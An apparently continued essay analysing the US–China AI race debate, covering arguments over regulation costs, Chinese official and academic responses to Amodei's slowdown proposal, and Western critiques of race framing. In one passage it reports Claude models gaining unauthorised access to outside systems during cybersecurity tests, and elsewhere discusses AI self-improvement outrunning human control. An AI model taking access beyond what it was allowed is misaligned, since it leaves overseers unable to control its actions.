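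Rohit Krishnan answered him in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He accepts that 1% to 2% is a reasonable estimate of the extra cost but thinks cost is the wrong measure. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, and he thinks the department slows the other 78,000 by much more than 2.5%. He argues that a company that must wait for approval tries fewer ideas, and that talented young researchers may not want to work there.

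In the comments Alexander replied that his 1% already included delay and complexity, so Krishnan was counting them twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander was modelling friction as a tax, whereas he himself was modelling it as a "structural limit on velocity".

The difference matters because a tax is paid once for each model, whereas a lower speed loses more time every year. If rules make American developers a fraction *s* slower than Chinese ones for *T* years, the lead shrinks by *s* × *T*. A 1% slowdown over three years would shrink it by 11 days. Using up a three-month lead in that time would take a slowdown of about 8%, and a six-month lead about 17%. Krishnan does not show that the rules Alexander describes would have so large an effect, and the Facebook example gives the size of the department but not of the slowdown. A commenter on his blog noted that the leading companies already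 do nearly everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, in which case a law would slow them less, though it would also achieve less. Part of any slowdown would also spread to Chinese developers who learn from American models, because those models would come out later.

Krishnan also worries that rules rarely stay small, citing finance after 2008 and aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander uses the same attacks to argue for modest rules. He says governments overreact to disasters, so a modest rule that prevents one could spare the industry much harsher rules later. They could both be right, in which case the choice depends on how likely a disaster is and whether the modest rule would prevent it.

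Alexander and Krishnan also disagree about what happens if AI starts to improve itself. Krishnan argues that if the race is close and the first country to build superintelligence wins permanently, even a small delay could be a disaster. This objection has become more serious since their exchange, because Amodei and others now say that such self-improvement has begun. But Amodei also fears that fast self-improvement could outrun human control, which makes safety rules more valuable even as it makes delay more dangerous. Alexander calls giving up rules for a 1% or 2% gain in speed "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". Krishnan doubts that the rules now proposed would do much to reduce the danger. That seems the better objection, since a rule that does not make AI safer would not justify even a five-day delay.

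### How much a slowdown costs

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on safety. If American companies slowed down alone for that long, they would use up any lead in the range that Bessent and Trump have given. Bessent's argument is therefore strong against a long unilateral pause, which Amodei does not propose. It is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks, and it hardly applies to a requirement to publish a safety policy.

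The Trump administration has itself accepted short delays. In June 2026 it pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh. That is 11% to 22% of a lead of three to six months, and several times the delay in the first row of the table. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic could keep developing new models during that time. The Center for American Progress adds that the administration now runs what amounts to a secret licensing system for American frontier models, from which Chinese open-weight models are exempt. That design suggests that the officials behind it did not think every week was decisive.

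### Opponents of safety rules and the accusation

Much of the talk about a race with China comes from opponents of safety regulation, who cite China as a reason to reject it, even though the accusation of anti-China framing is aimed at Western safety arguments. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, blames alarm about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Basu reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). Beijing saw the push for a slowdown as an attack on China, but on 14 September, the day it answered Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

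Some of these opponents can also be accused of inconsistency. Alexander says Sacks fought safety rules while working to loosen controls on chip exports, which by Alexander's figures would shrink America's lead far more than the rules would. Supporters of chip sales reply that selling to China keeps it from developing its own chips. Alexander answers that China will develop them anyway because it wants to be self-sufficient. In September Sacks told the AI companies that if they did not want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the belief that an American slowdown would let China win the race. Krishnan, who is also sceptical of regulation, agrees that there is a lot of motivated reasoning among its opponents and thinks chip embargoes are probably good.

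The accusation still fits part of the safety movement. Alexander writes that its members "actually want to win the race with China" because they do not want dictators to have superintelligence, and he cites a report that effective altruists in Washington were behind some of the strongest bills to preserve the American lead. A critic of anti-China framing therefore has to say whether the objection is to Amodei and Alexander, who invoke China to support safety rules together with chip controls, or to Sacks and Trump, who invoke it to resist the rules.

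## The accusation as made in China

China's government had an answer to the free-world framing almost three years before Amodei published his essay. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It gives every country an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system, so a one-party state has the same claim to the technology as a democracy. The initiative opposes ideological lines and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", the usual Chinese official term for sanctions and export controls. On safety, it calls for AI to remain under human control.

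Chinese officials have described the competition in these terms ever since. In their account, a few countries and companies want to keep AI to themselves, and everyone else wants access to it. They combine this criticism of American monopoly with an offer to help other countries benefit from AI. According to ABC News, Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI and called for a governance framework among the countries of the Global South, the poorer states of Africa, Asia and Latin America. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, China's envoy Jia Guide said that his country was helping others share the benefits of AI and wanted to bridge the divides between them, according to the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

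That offer is political too. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, has repeatedly tested Chinese models and found that they advance the party's political goals, for example by suppressing speech it considers sensitive. Its article *China's Global AI Firewall* also describes frameworks for exporting Chinese AI products and governance through the UN, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Unlike the UN, BRICS and the Shanghai organisation choose their members, but neither tries to stop outsiders from developing AI, which is what the 2023 initiative objects to.

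Beijing's commitment to openness may not last either. In July 2026 Xi backed open source in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether he will continue to do so if a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. It considers three possibilities: companies keep releasing everything, they restrict their strongest models to chosen organisations as Anthropic did, or the state takes over the industry. Only continued release would preserve the contrast Chinese officials draw with American companies.

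### The government and the state press

The Foreign Ministry has made only general statements. When a reporter asked about the global AI race on 5 June 2026, spokesperson Mao Ning replied that major countries should not own AI and that it was even less acceptable for contest and rivalry to dominate it (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries*, 2026). She then listed China's proposals, including a World AI Cooperation Organization.

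Guo Jiakun's reply of 14 September is harder to interpret in Chinese than in English. The phrase translated as "fearmongering" literally means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". According to the state news agency's report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026), the reporter had mentioned both the call for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. The "threat" could therefore be AI itself, in which case Guo was dismissing the safety warnings, or China, in which case he was objecting only to the framing. The agency chose the first reading for its headline, which refers to "AI threat narratives".

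Other official statements fit the narrower objection better. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing released an updated AI risk framework even as it rejected an American-led slowdown. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026) reports that Xi said AI "must be kept under human control" during his visit to Washington later that month. These statements need careful reading because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A minister of state security may be thinking of threats to the party as much as runaway AI.

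The Global Times was much blunter. On 13 September it accused Amodei of using a "Cold War playbook", and its reporters counted 12 mentions of China in his essay. The Chinese text of its commentary, in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), begins by comparing his proposal to a campaign against "involution", Chinese slang for competition that exhausts everyone and benefits nobody. It then grants that AI's rapid progress has brought safety risks and the danger of losing control, a problem all of humanity shares, but objects to Amodei's proposed response.

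The writers argue that AI that escapes control in one country can harm every other country, so any useful slowdown has to include all the important developers. They say China cannot be left out because it is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI. Yet Amodei would first cut China off from chips, widen the gap and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions. The writers conclude that his real aim is to contain China and keep it out of global governance. They compare his plan to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on chip and AI supply chains that does not include China. They also argue that splitting the industry would raise the cost of trial and error and make a loss of control more likely.

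This last claim is plausible, since developers who do not talk to each other will repeat each other's mistakes, but the newspaper gives no example. It also ignores the opposite effect, that a developer with fewer chips may take longer to build anything dangerous. And it treats all of Amodei's measures as containment. A ban on chip sales denies Chinese companies something they would otherwise buy, while better protection for model weights only keeps them from getting what they would have to steal. A government that wanted safety cooperation could accept better protection for weights while still objecting to the chip ban.

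Before Amodei's essay appeared, China's Commerce Ministry had responded to the American advisory on distillation by accusing the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Amodei's call for a crackdown on distillation then seemed to confirm that accusation.

### Scholars on motives and risks

Chinese academics have mostly concentrated on what Anthropic gains. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese access to American models to protect his company's competitive advantage. Xiao's published remarks do not discuss whether the dangers are real. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, gave a fuller account in the same report, which People's Daily reprinted. He said that technology companies gain in the short term from making AI look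 more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. In his view, a company that seems to control the fate of nations looks like strategic infrastructure, which makes it more important to policymakers, keeps out competitors and raises its valuation. But he also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

Xin Qiang, the deputy head of Fudan University's centre for American studies, said in the Global Times that American officials were pushing safety and long-term risks aside because they feared that slowing down or regulating would help China catch up. His complaint applies to Trump and Bessent more than to Amodei, who wants rules. It also assumes that the risks matter. Xin added that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages or constraining other countries' development. Chen, whose article quotes him, treats recent failures at American companies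 as real, including four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

The most detailed academic version of the accusation is *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, which five researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre published on 17 June 2026. It responds to *When AI Builds Itself*, a report of 4 June in which Anthropic warned that AI might soon design its own successors and called for a way to slow or pause frontier development. The researchers note that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days before the report, and a week after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. They argue that the report's figures served two purposes. The claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, for example, might both frighten regulators and impress investors.

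The researchers also note that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. They suggest that his later change of mind, at the peak of Anthropic's valuation, was no coincidence. The dates also fit the explanation Amodei gives in his September essay, that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

A larger weakness is that the Fudan researchers can fit almost any conduct into their account. When Anthropic took a Pentagon contract in 2025, they saw the company as entangled with American power. When it later refused to drop its limits on military use, they treated the refusal as part of its brand. But the administration responded to the refusal by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. This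 doesn't prove that the company was sincere, but the researchers should at least count it as evidence against a commercial motive.

The researchers make a better point about whom Anthropic's limits protect. The company refuses to let Claude take part in mass surveillance of Americans, but that limit does not protect a person in Shanghai. The researchers also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They overstate their case when they say that the company's other limit, on fully autonomous weapons, also mainly protects Americans, because the American military would be more likely to use such weapons abroad. Still, a Chinese reader has reason to doubt that Anthropic's idea of "safety" includes China's safety, regardless of anyone's motives.

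The researchers doubt that any pause would work. Developers can train models secretly in private data centres, no independent body checks on them, and several companies now run models on classified military networks. The technology could also advance by several generations while a treaty was being negotiated. These are serious obstacles. The claim that a pause could not cover all of the thousands of start-ups and university laboratories is weaker, because very few organisations have the compute to train a frontier model.

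They concede relatively little about the danger itself. Near the end they describe the US Commerce Department's 12 June directive telling Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. They then restate Anthropic's worry that AI could advance faster than governments can respond. They do not dispute this worry, but joke that Trump and his commerce secretary may have read the company's proposal closely.

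The Fudan analysis also tests the Global Times' argument, because it responds to the June proposal, which was more even-handed than the September essay. Anthropic wanted leading developers in several countries to pause together under the same conditions, with checks. The Fudan researchers understood that this would require both the United States and China to take part, but they were hardly less suspicious than the Global Times. They do not speak for Beijing, but their reaction suggests that dropping the chip restrictions would not by itself win over Amodei's Chinese critics.

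### Liu Shengyu's post

Liu Shengyu wrote his post after DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model on 13 September. He writes kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out a model's calculations, and he expected AI to do this as well as he could within six months to a year. He kept working because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. In Zhang's translation, he concluded that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". Bessent makes nearly the same argument about countries.

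Liu imagined two futures. One was communism, in which AI would make everyone much better off. The other resembled the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, with a few technology companies controlling most resources and everyone else left with weak AI. He thought Anthropic would bring about the second. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be, in severity, "no less than letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies", though he acknowledged that he was putting it dramatically. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably considered it a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

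Liu and Amodei both believe that AI will give its owner enormous power, that competitors will not stop developing it and that the wrong owner would be a catastrophe. Liu fears that this owner will be an unelected company, not the authoritarian state that Amodei fears. Liu proposes giving the best models to everyone. That would limit the power of any single developer, but people would still need chips to run the models. Open release also does nothing about misuse, the danger that worries Amodei's supporters most.

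The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (Park, 2026). On 15 September Liu added that he had not mainly wanted to write about how unlikeable Anthropic was, and that the views were his own. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. Zhang found sympathetic coverage in the technology outlets Huxiu and 36Kr and in the state-owned Yicai. On Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two sites popular with Chinese engineers, comments were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human".

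Zhang stresses that this anger came from the people in China who have the closest contact with American AI researchers. She writes that Chinese technologists thought until recently that the two groups shared the same hopes and business sense, but are now beginning to conclude that the Americans are driven only by hostility to China. Her evidence is a set of comments on one popular post, so it cannot show how many engineers think this. Her account is at least consistent with Lin (2026), whose *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* describes Chinese developers who dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy. Lin also describes leading Chinese companies as determined to do whatever it takes to overtake the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that only Americans see AI as a race.

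### What press control does to the evidence

The Chinese state owns the Global Times, People's Daily and Beijing Daily. When Beijing Daily reposts a Global Times commentary and People's Daily reprints a Global Times report, they are repeating one newspaper's view. The experts in such reports may well believe what they say, but the editors choose whom to interview and what to print. The shortage of Chinese voices defending Amodei is therefore weak evidence of how many Chinese people agree with him.

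State control also affects writers outside the state press. Liu broke off his description of communism, saying he was worried about getting past the censors. His post was still online on 18 September, which shows that the authorities tolerated it but not that they encouraged it. Online support may also be spontaneous, though people who disagreed had less reason to feel safe saying so.

State media also cite the foreign press to gain credibility. The People's Daily reprint cites the BBC and the Associated Press, and says that The Atlantic "raised similar questions" about Amodei. But the words it quotes are the magazine's description of what sceptics think of him, not its own view. Guancha's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026) retells a long Guardian article about hawkish American AI companies and introduces it as an absurd narrative spreading through the United States. Guancha is a nationalist news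 site, yet it keeps the Guardian's distinctions: Amodei is the loudest hawk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg think more in economic terms, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang supports the use of Chinese models.

A controlled press shows what the authorities are willing to have people read. On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report, whose headline mentioned an American researcher's "doomsday warning", in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. On 13 September Global Times wrote about a Cold War. The most natural explanation is that the authorities accepted such warnings until they came with curbs on China. But the earlier report also made American companies look reckless, and a state newspaper might have published it for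 that reason.

Many Chinese people may be less worried about losing control of AI because they trust in strict government control, a reason unrelated to propaganda or anger at Washington. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo, says many expect the authorities to shut down an AI that went rogue, cut off the internet and arrest those responsible. That confidence may be misplaced, since copies of the AI could be running abroad by then. But it means a Chinese reader can find Amodei's warnings exaggerated without thinking he is lying.

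### Belief mistaken for a plot

Zhang thinks Chinese analysts often misread American motives. Analysts in Beijing read the same posts and papers as their counterparts in Washington, but look for the real reasons behind them in balance sheets and opinion polls. She traces this to a habit of conspiratorial thinking from the Maoist decades, which leads them to search for a well-coordinated plot against China and to miss how strongly Americans believe what they say and how much they disagree with each other.

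At a machine-learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, Zhang explained Amodei's worldview to a Chinese attendee with years of experience around AI. She said Amodei believed in liberal democracy and expected AI to bring enormous power, so he wanted democracies to have it first. The man was baffled. "It's this straightforward?" he asked, and wondered whether there was anything else.

One conversation is weak evidence, but the published commentary contains similar mistakes. The Global Times headline places Amodei in America's "tech right", although a Republican administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using his company's products and its AI adviser David Sacks was among his fiercest critics. The commentary under it also fails to distinguish his aims from Washington's, although Trump played down calls for a slowdown that same day. The Fudan researchers know these disputes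 well, and quote both Sacks and Altman, who described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". But they treat these remarks mainly as support for their suspicion of Anthropic, and give less weight to them as evidence of divisions among Americans.

Chinese writing on openness has a similar problem. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* analyses an essay from Beijing Cultural Review, a platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals, that presents DeepSeek's rise as a challenge to American monopoly. Jeffrey Ding, who published Lu's analysis in his newsletter ChinAI, found the essay's comparisons too crude and wrote that Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy. Meta and other American companies have also released open-weight models, so the two countries are less clearly divided than the essay's title suggests.

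If Zhang is right, the charge of a commercial motive is weaker, but the charge of ideology is stronger. Amodei would then favour chip controls because he sincerely divides the world into democracies and autocracies, which is what the 2023 initiative objects to. This might be even worse for Beijing, because a company that wanted only profit might drop its demands if China offered it a market, whereas a believer would keep making them. Chinese researchers who lose access to chips are also affected in the same way whether or not he is sincere.

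### Cooperation under chip limits

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American organisation, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wanted it while restricting China's access to frontier compute. Her question raises an objection that does not depend on anyone's motives or on who owns the Global Times.

Even an equal slowdown would prolong the American lead, which gives Beijing a reason to hesitate and Xin's complaint about locking in advantages some substance. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and both countries agree to work at half speed. The difference in ability stays the same, but Chinese developers now need 12 months to cover it. More generally, a lag of *L* months becomes *L*/*s* months when everyone works at a fraction *s* of the old speed.

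Now suppose that chip controls hold Chinese developers to a quarter of their old speed while the Americans work at half speed. After a year the Americans have made six months' worth of progress and the Chinese three, so the American lead has grown from six months' worth to nine. China would then need three years to reach the point the Americans have already reached. These numbers are invented, but Amodei himself aims to widen the lead over three to five years.

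His supporters reply that a lead gives more time for safety and strengthens the American position in negotiations. That explains why Washington might want this sequence, but not why Beijing would agree to it. A government that expected its position to worsen might settle early, which would suit Amodei, or it might invest heavily in its own chips and put off serious talks until it had caught up.

The language used about China matters separately from the dispute over chips. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, argues that China will not negotiate after Amodei has labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The adviser admits that the study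 concerned the public, not the leaders who would negotiate. Governments have often bargained with rivals they insulted, but an insult can make concessions harder to defend at home.

Removing the insults and the chip controls might not be enough, either. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as essential to its sovereignty. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. Amodei's coalition would admit China only after the democracies had written the rules.

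## The accusation as made by Western critics

Many Americans and Europeans reject the free-world framing without wanting to defend the Chinese government. Some want much stricter rules for AI companies and think the companies use China as an excuse to avoid them. Others want fewer rules and think Amodei uses fear to get new ones passed. Unlike Liu Shengyu, these critics do not have to get past censors, but several have employers, funders or investments with a stake in the argument.

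### Jeffrey Ding's answer to Anthropic

About two weeks after Anthropic published its two scenarios for 2028, Jeffrey Ding replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares the company's policy papers to religious dogma and lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded.

The most important claim is that a better model quickly becomes military and economic power. Anthropic wrote that a regime with a new capability could field it "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that all of them spread slowly. Armies took decades to electrify, and the gains came mainly from better communication, transport and logistics, not from eye-catching weapons. He expects AI to spread slowly too, because organisations must change how they work. His example is a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a software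 product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked. A whole army or economy would have to make similar adjustments.

Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. Scott Alexander, by contrast, expects China to be best at putting AI to use, and Anthropic assumes the same in its bad scenario. If Ding is right, America could stay ahead in practice even if Chinese models were just as good. The case for chip controls would also be weaker, because China could build its own chip industry in the decade or more before AI changed the balance of power.

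A reader who admired Ding's book replied under the post that Ding was not taking seriously the prospect of massive, rapid improvement. Ding does allow that AI could break the pattern if it speeds up its own development. It might, because an AI that can do remote work could do part of the adapting itself, whereas electricity could not redesign factories to use it better. Some uses also need hardly any diffusion. A small team with one exceptional model could attack a foreign power grid or carry out AI research while the rest of the economy worked as before. Ding sees "some validity" in Anthropic's fear that Beijing would have had first access to a Chinese Mythos, because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might apply. But he finds those rules ambiguous and is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

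He also jokes that people have been telling him since 2017 that AI as capable as humans is two years away. This is his weakest argument. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI was arguably already in the early stages of speeding up its own development, because so much engineering depends on coding agents. They oppose racing, so they had no reason to favour Anthropic's timeline. Ding's case now depends far more on slow adoption than on slow progress.

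Ding's second strong objection is that Anthropic offers a false choice between democratic AI under its own guidance and authoritarian AI everywhere. He thinks AI surveillance is worth worrying about, but that it is a big leap from China keeping pace to repression taking hold around the world. American policymakers once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it didn't liberate China, Russia or Iran. Ding thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake in reverse by expecting Chinese AI to spread authoritarianism. This is a good answer to the claim that Chinese technology would make other countries authoritarian. It does less to answer Amodei's fear about countries that are already authoritarian, where a dictator who no longer needs obedient soldiers is harder to remove.

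Ding also denies that there is an all-American or all-Chinese "stack", meaning the chips, software and models that make up a working AI system. Perplexity, an American AI start-up, lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Perplexity previously offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to remove censorship, so using a Chinese model doesn't have to mean accepting the Communist Party's restrictions. But an American company can replace Kimi fairly easily, while a Chinese developer has few substitutes for the best American chips, which is why export controls have any effect.

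These objections support the claim that Western companies exaggerate the threat from China, though they concern a prediction more than the facts about China today. In a footnote, Ding also charges Anthropic with double standards, doubting that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books is the right one to complain about distillation.

Another footnote questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer. Ding cites Stuart Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams racing to build AI. In the model, when teams do not know one another's abilities, adding competitors makes the outcome more dangerous at low levels of capability but less dangerous at high ones. The model is too simple to settle the matter, but it shows that more competition need not mean less safety. Ding welcomes Anthropic's wish for safety talks with China and says the company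 should admit that tighter chip controls would undermine them, even if the controls are worth the harm to the talks.

Dan Wang, another China specialist, makes an objection that would apply even if AI progressed quickly. In remarks published by the Lowy Institute, he says he is sceptical only of the "decisive strategic advantage" that adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain. He expects Chinese developers to follow closely, and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Anthropic answers that an early lead may grow, because AI will help build better AI. Wang would be wrong if that sped up the leader's progress so much that its rivals could not catch up by copying it.

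### Whether talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned early on that the race narrative could be dangerous even without an actual race. They thought it might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the narrative had some basis, since China had announced ambitious goals for AI and companies were competing for a small pool of researchers.

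Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, went further in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the fiction is that China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted this story almost entirely by themselves. He still finds it "plausible", in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI will reach a point at which the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely.

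He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke explained his view in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that American companies were racing each other to AGI (AI that matches people at most mental work) and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify the race. They still expected rivalry between the United States and China, and did not call Chinese AI governance perfect.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson, argues that the AI race does not exist and, separately, that it is not worth running. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues the same but acknowledges that some people already believe in the race. Such beliefs matter because they can start a race where there was none.

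The earlier example of a government that fears losing control of AI shows how. With those invented payoffs, holding back was the better choice if the chance that the other side held back was above 3/7, or about 43%. Suppose that Washington and Beijing each put that chance at 50%:

1. Holding back is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 to each, and racing is worth 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5. Both hold back.
2. American companies persuade Washington that China is racing, and its estimate drops to 30%. Holding back is now worth 3 and racing 3.9, so the United States races.
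3. Beijing notices and lowers its own estimate. China races too, and the companies' claim is now true.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, where each side wants to cooperate but only if it trusts the other to do the same. The story can't have this effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side races whatever it believes about the other. So the warning about self-fulfilling talk applies mainly to governments that take the danger of losing control seriously. It may not apply much to a president who calls that danger a hoax, since he would have reason to race even if he trusted Beijing.

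There is a little evidence of this process. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Liu's remark about having "no choice" but to join an arms race is similar, though he was thinking of companies. These are the remarks of only two people. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, makes the general claim more strongly. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises the contributors' view as being that the framing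 is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself.

Those who warn about China can reply that Beijing started the race. In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer itself says American fears of a race began with that plan. The plan gave Americans something real to react to, although wanting to lead in a technology is not the same as racing to superintelligence. The scholarship therefore supports the claim that the usual picture of China is misleading. It gives weaker support to the claim that the framing distorts policy, because it offers a plausible mechanism but little proof.

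Rendall and colleagues also object to Aschenbrenner's plan to win a lead first and negotiate afterwards. They say it assumes that China would not start a war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses, and that an American government would use its lead for safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest. They also fear that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator come to power in America. Amodei would address this fear by requiring members of his coalition to ban AI-powered repression at home, but a government that had already escaped control could ignore the ban.

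### Corporate power and the language of hygiene

In May 2021 Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak introduced a series of essays on China for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. They described the usual accounts of China's rise as often "Sinophobic, nationalistic, and self-contradictory". One example was the call for "clean networks" free of Chinese technology, a metaphor that makes anything Chinese sound dirty. They also objected to treating China as a single actor, because this hides both the gig workers who speak out about their conditions and the country's lively public debate about facial recognition.

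Kerry McInerney calls the arms-race narrative "deeply racialised" in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a peer-reviewed article that draws on Asian American studies, and complains that earlier critics had paid little attention to race. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) says that the two-sided picture of the US and China may misrepresent where in the world AI capabilities are, and calls for more research on other countries' strategies.

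The cleanliness metaphor comes from arguments about apps and networks, so it is poor evidence about today's AI safety advocates. Anthropic avoids such language and says it respects the Chinese people. Critics have a stronger case that Anthropic treats China as a single actor. Anthropic's defence is that the party can command any Chinese developer. That may be true in a military emergency, but it explains little about what those companies do the rest of the time.

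Whittaker and her colleagues want to hold both the United States and China to account. They think debating whose abuses are worse distracts from the abuses themselves. Their version of the double-standards charge is harder to dismiss than the Chinese government's because they do not use American failings to excuse Chinese ones.

The AI Now Institute's main complaint is about power. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) argues that technology companies and security officials increasingly used the race to fight regulation. A press photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which included the warning that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies." In 2021, twelve former security officials signed a letter making a similar case against new competition laws. AI Now reports that Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big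 technology companies.

Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, had made the companies' case openly in 2019, saying that China's big companies were "not going to be broken up". China's government soon weakened this argument by taking action against Alibaba and Tencent under its competition law. Some observers thought it mainly wanted to bring the companies back under control, but even so, it was not leaving them alone.

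By 2025 the AI Now Institute thought the industry had entered an "AI arms race 2.0", in which companies that had cited competition with China to resist regulation were now also citing it to seek public investment and subsidies. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says the arms race also helps companies avoid safety scrutiny of their military products.

OpenAI has cited competition with China to seek both government money and looser rules. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times. Every policy proposal referred to China, including one to loosen copyright rules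 for training data.

This is strong evidence that some companies use China for gain. The evidence is especially strong for Zuckerberg because his position changed. Two years before he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors, he jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer describes as a stunt to court Beijing. Aschenbrenner's case is less clear. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. He may have written the essay with the fund in mind, or he may have sincerely believed what he wrote and invested accordingly.

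Companies' positions also tend to match their commercial interests, which supports the charge of commercial motive. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by selling them everywhere, while Anthropic, which does not, wants controls on them. But this pattern could arise without cynicism. People who believe that AI is dangerous and that democracies must control it are more likely to found or join a company like Anthropic, and people who believe in open markets are more likely to run a company that profits from them.

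The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses its funding and describes the foundation's influence anyway, which makes it more credible on that subject.

### The charge that Anthropic wants to shut out rivals

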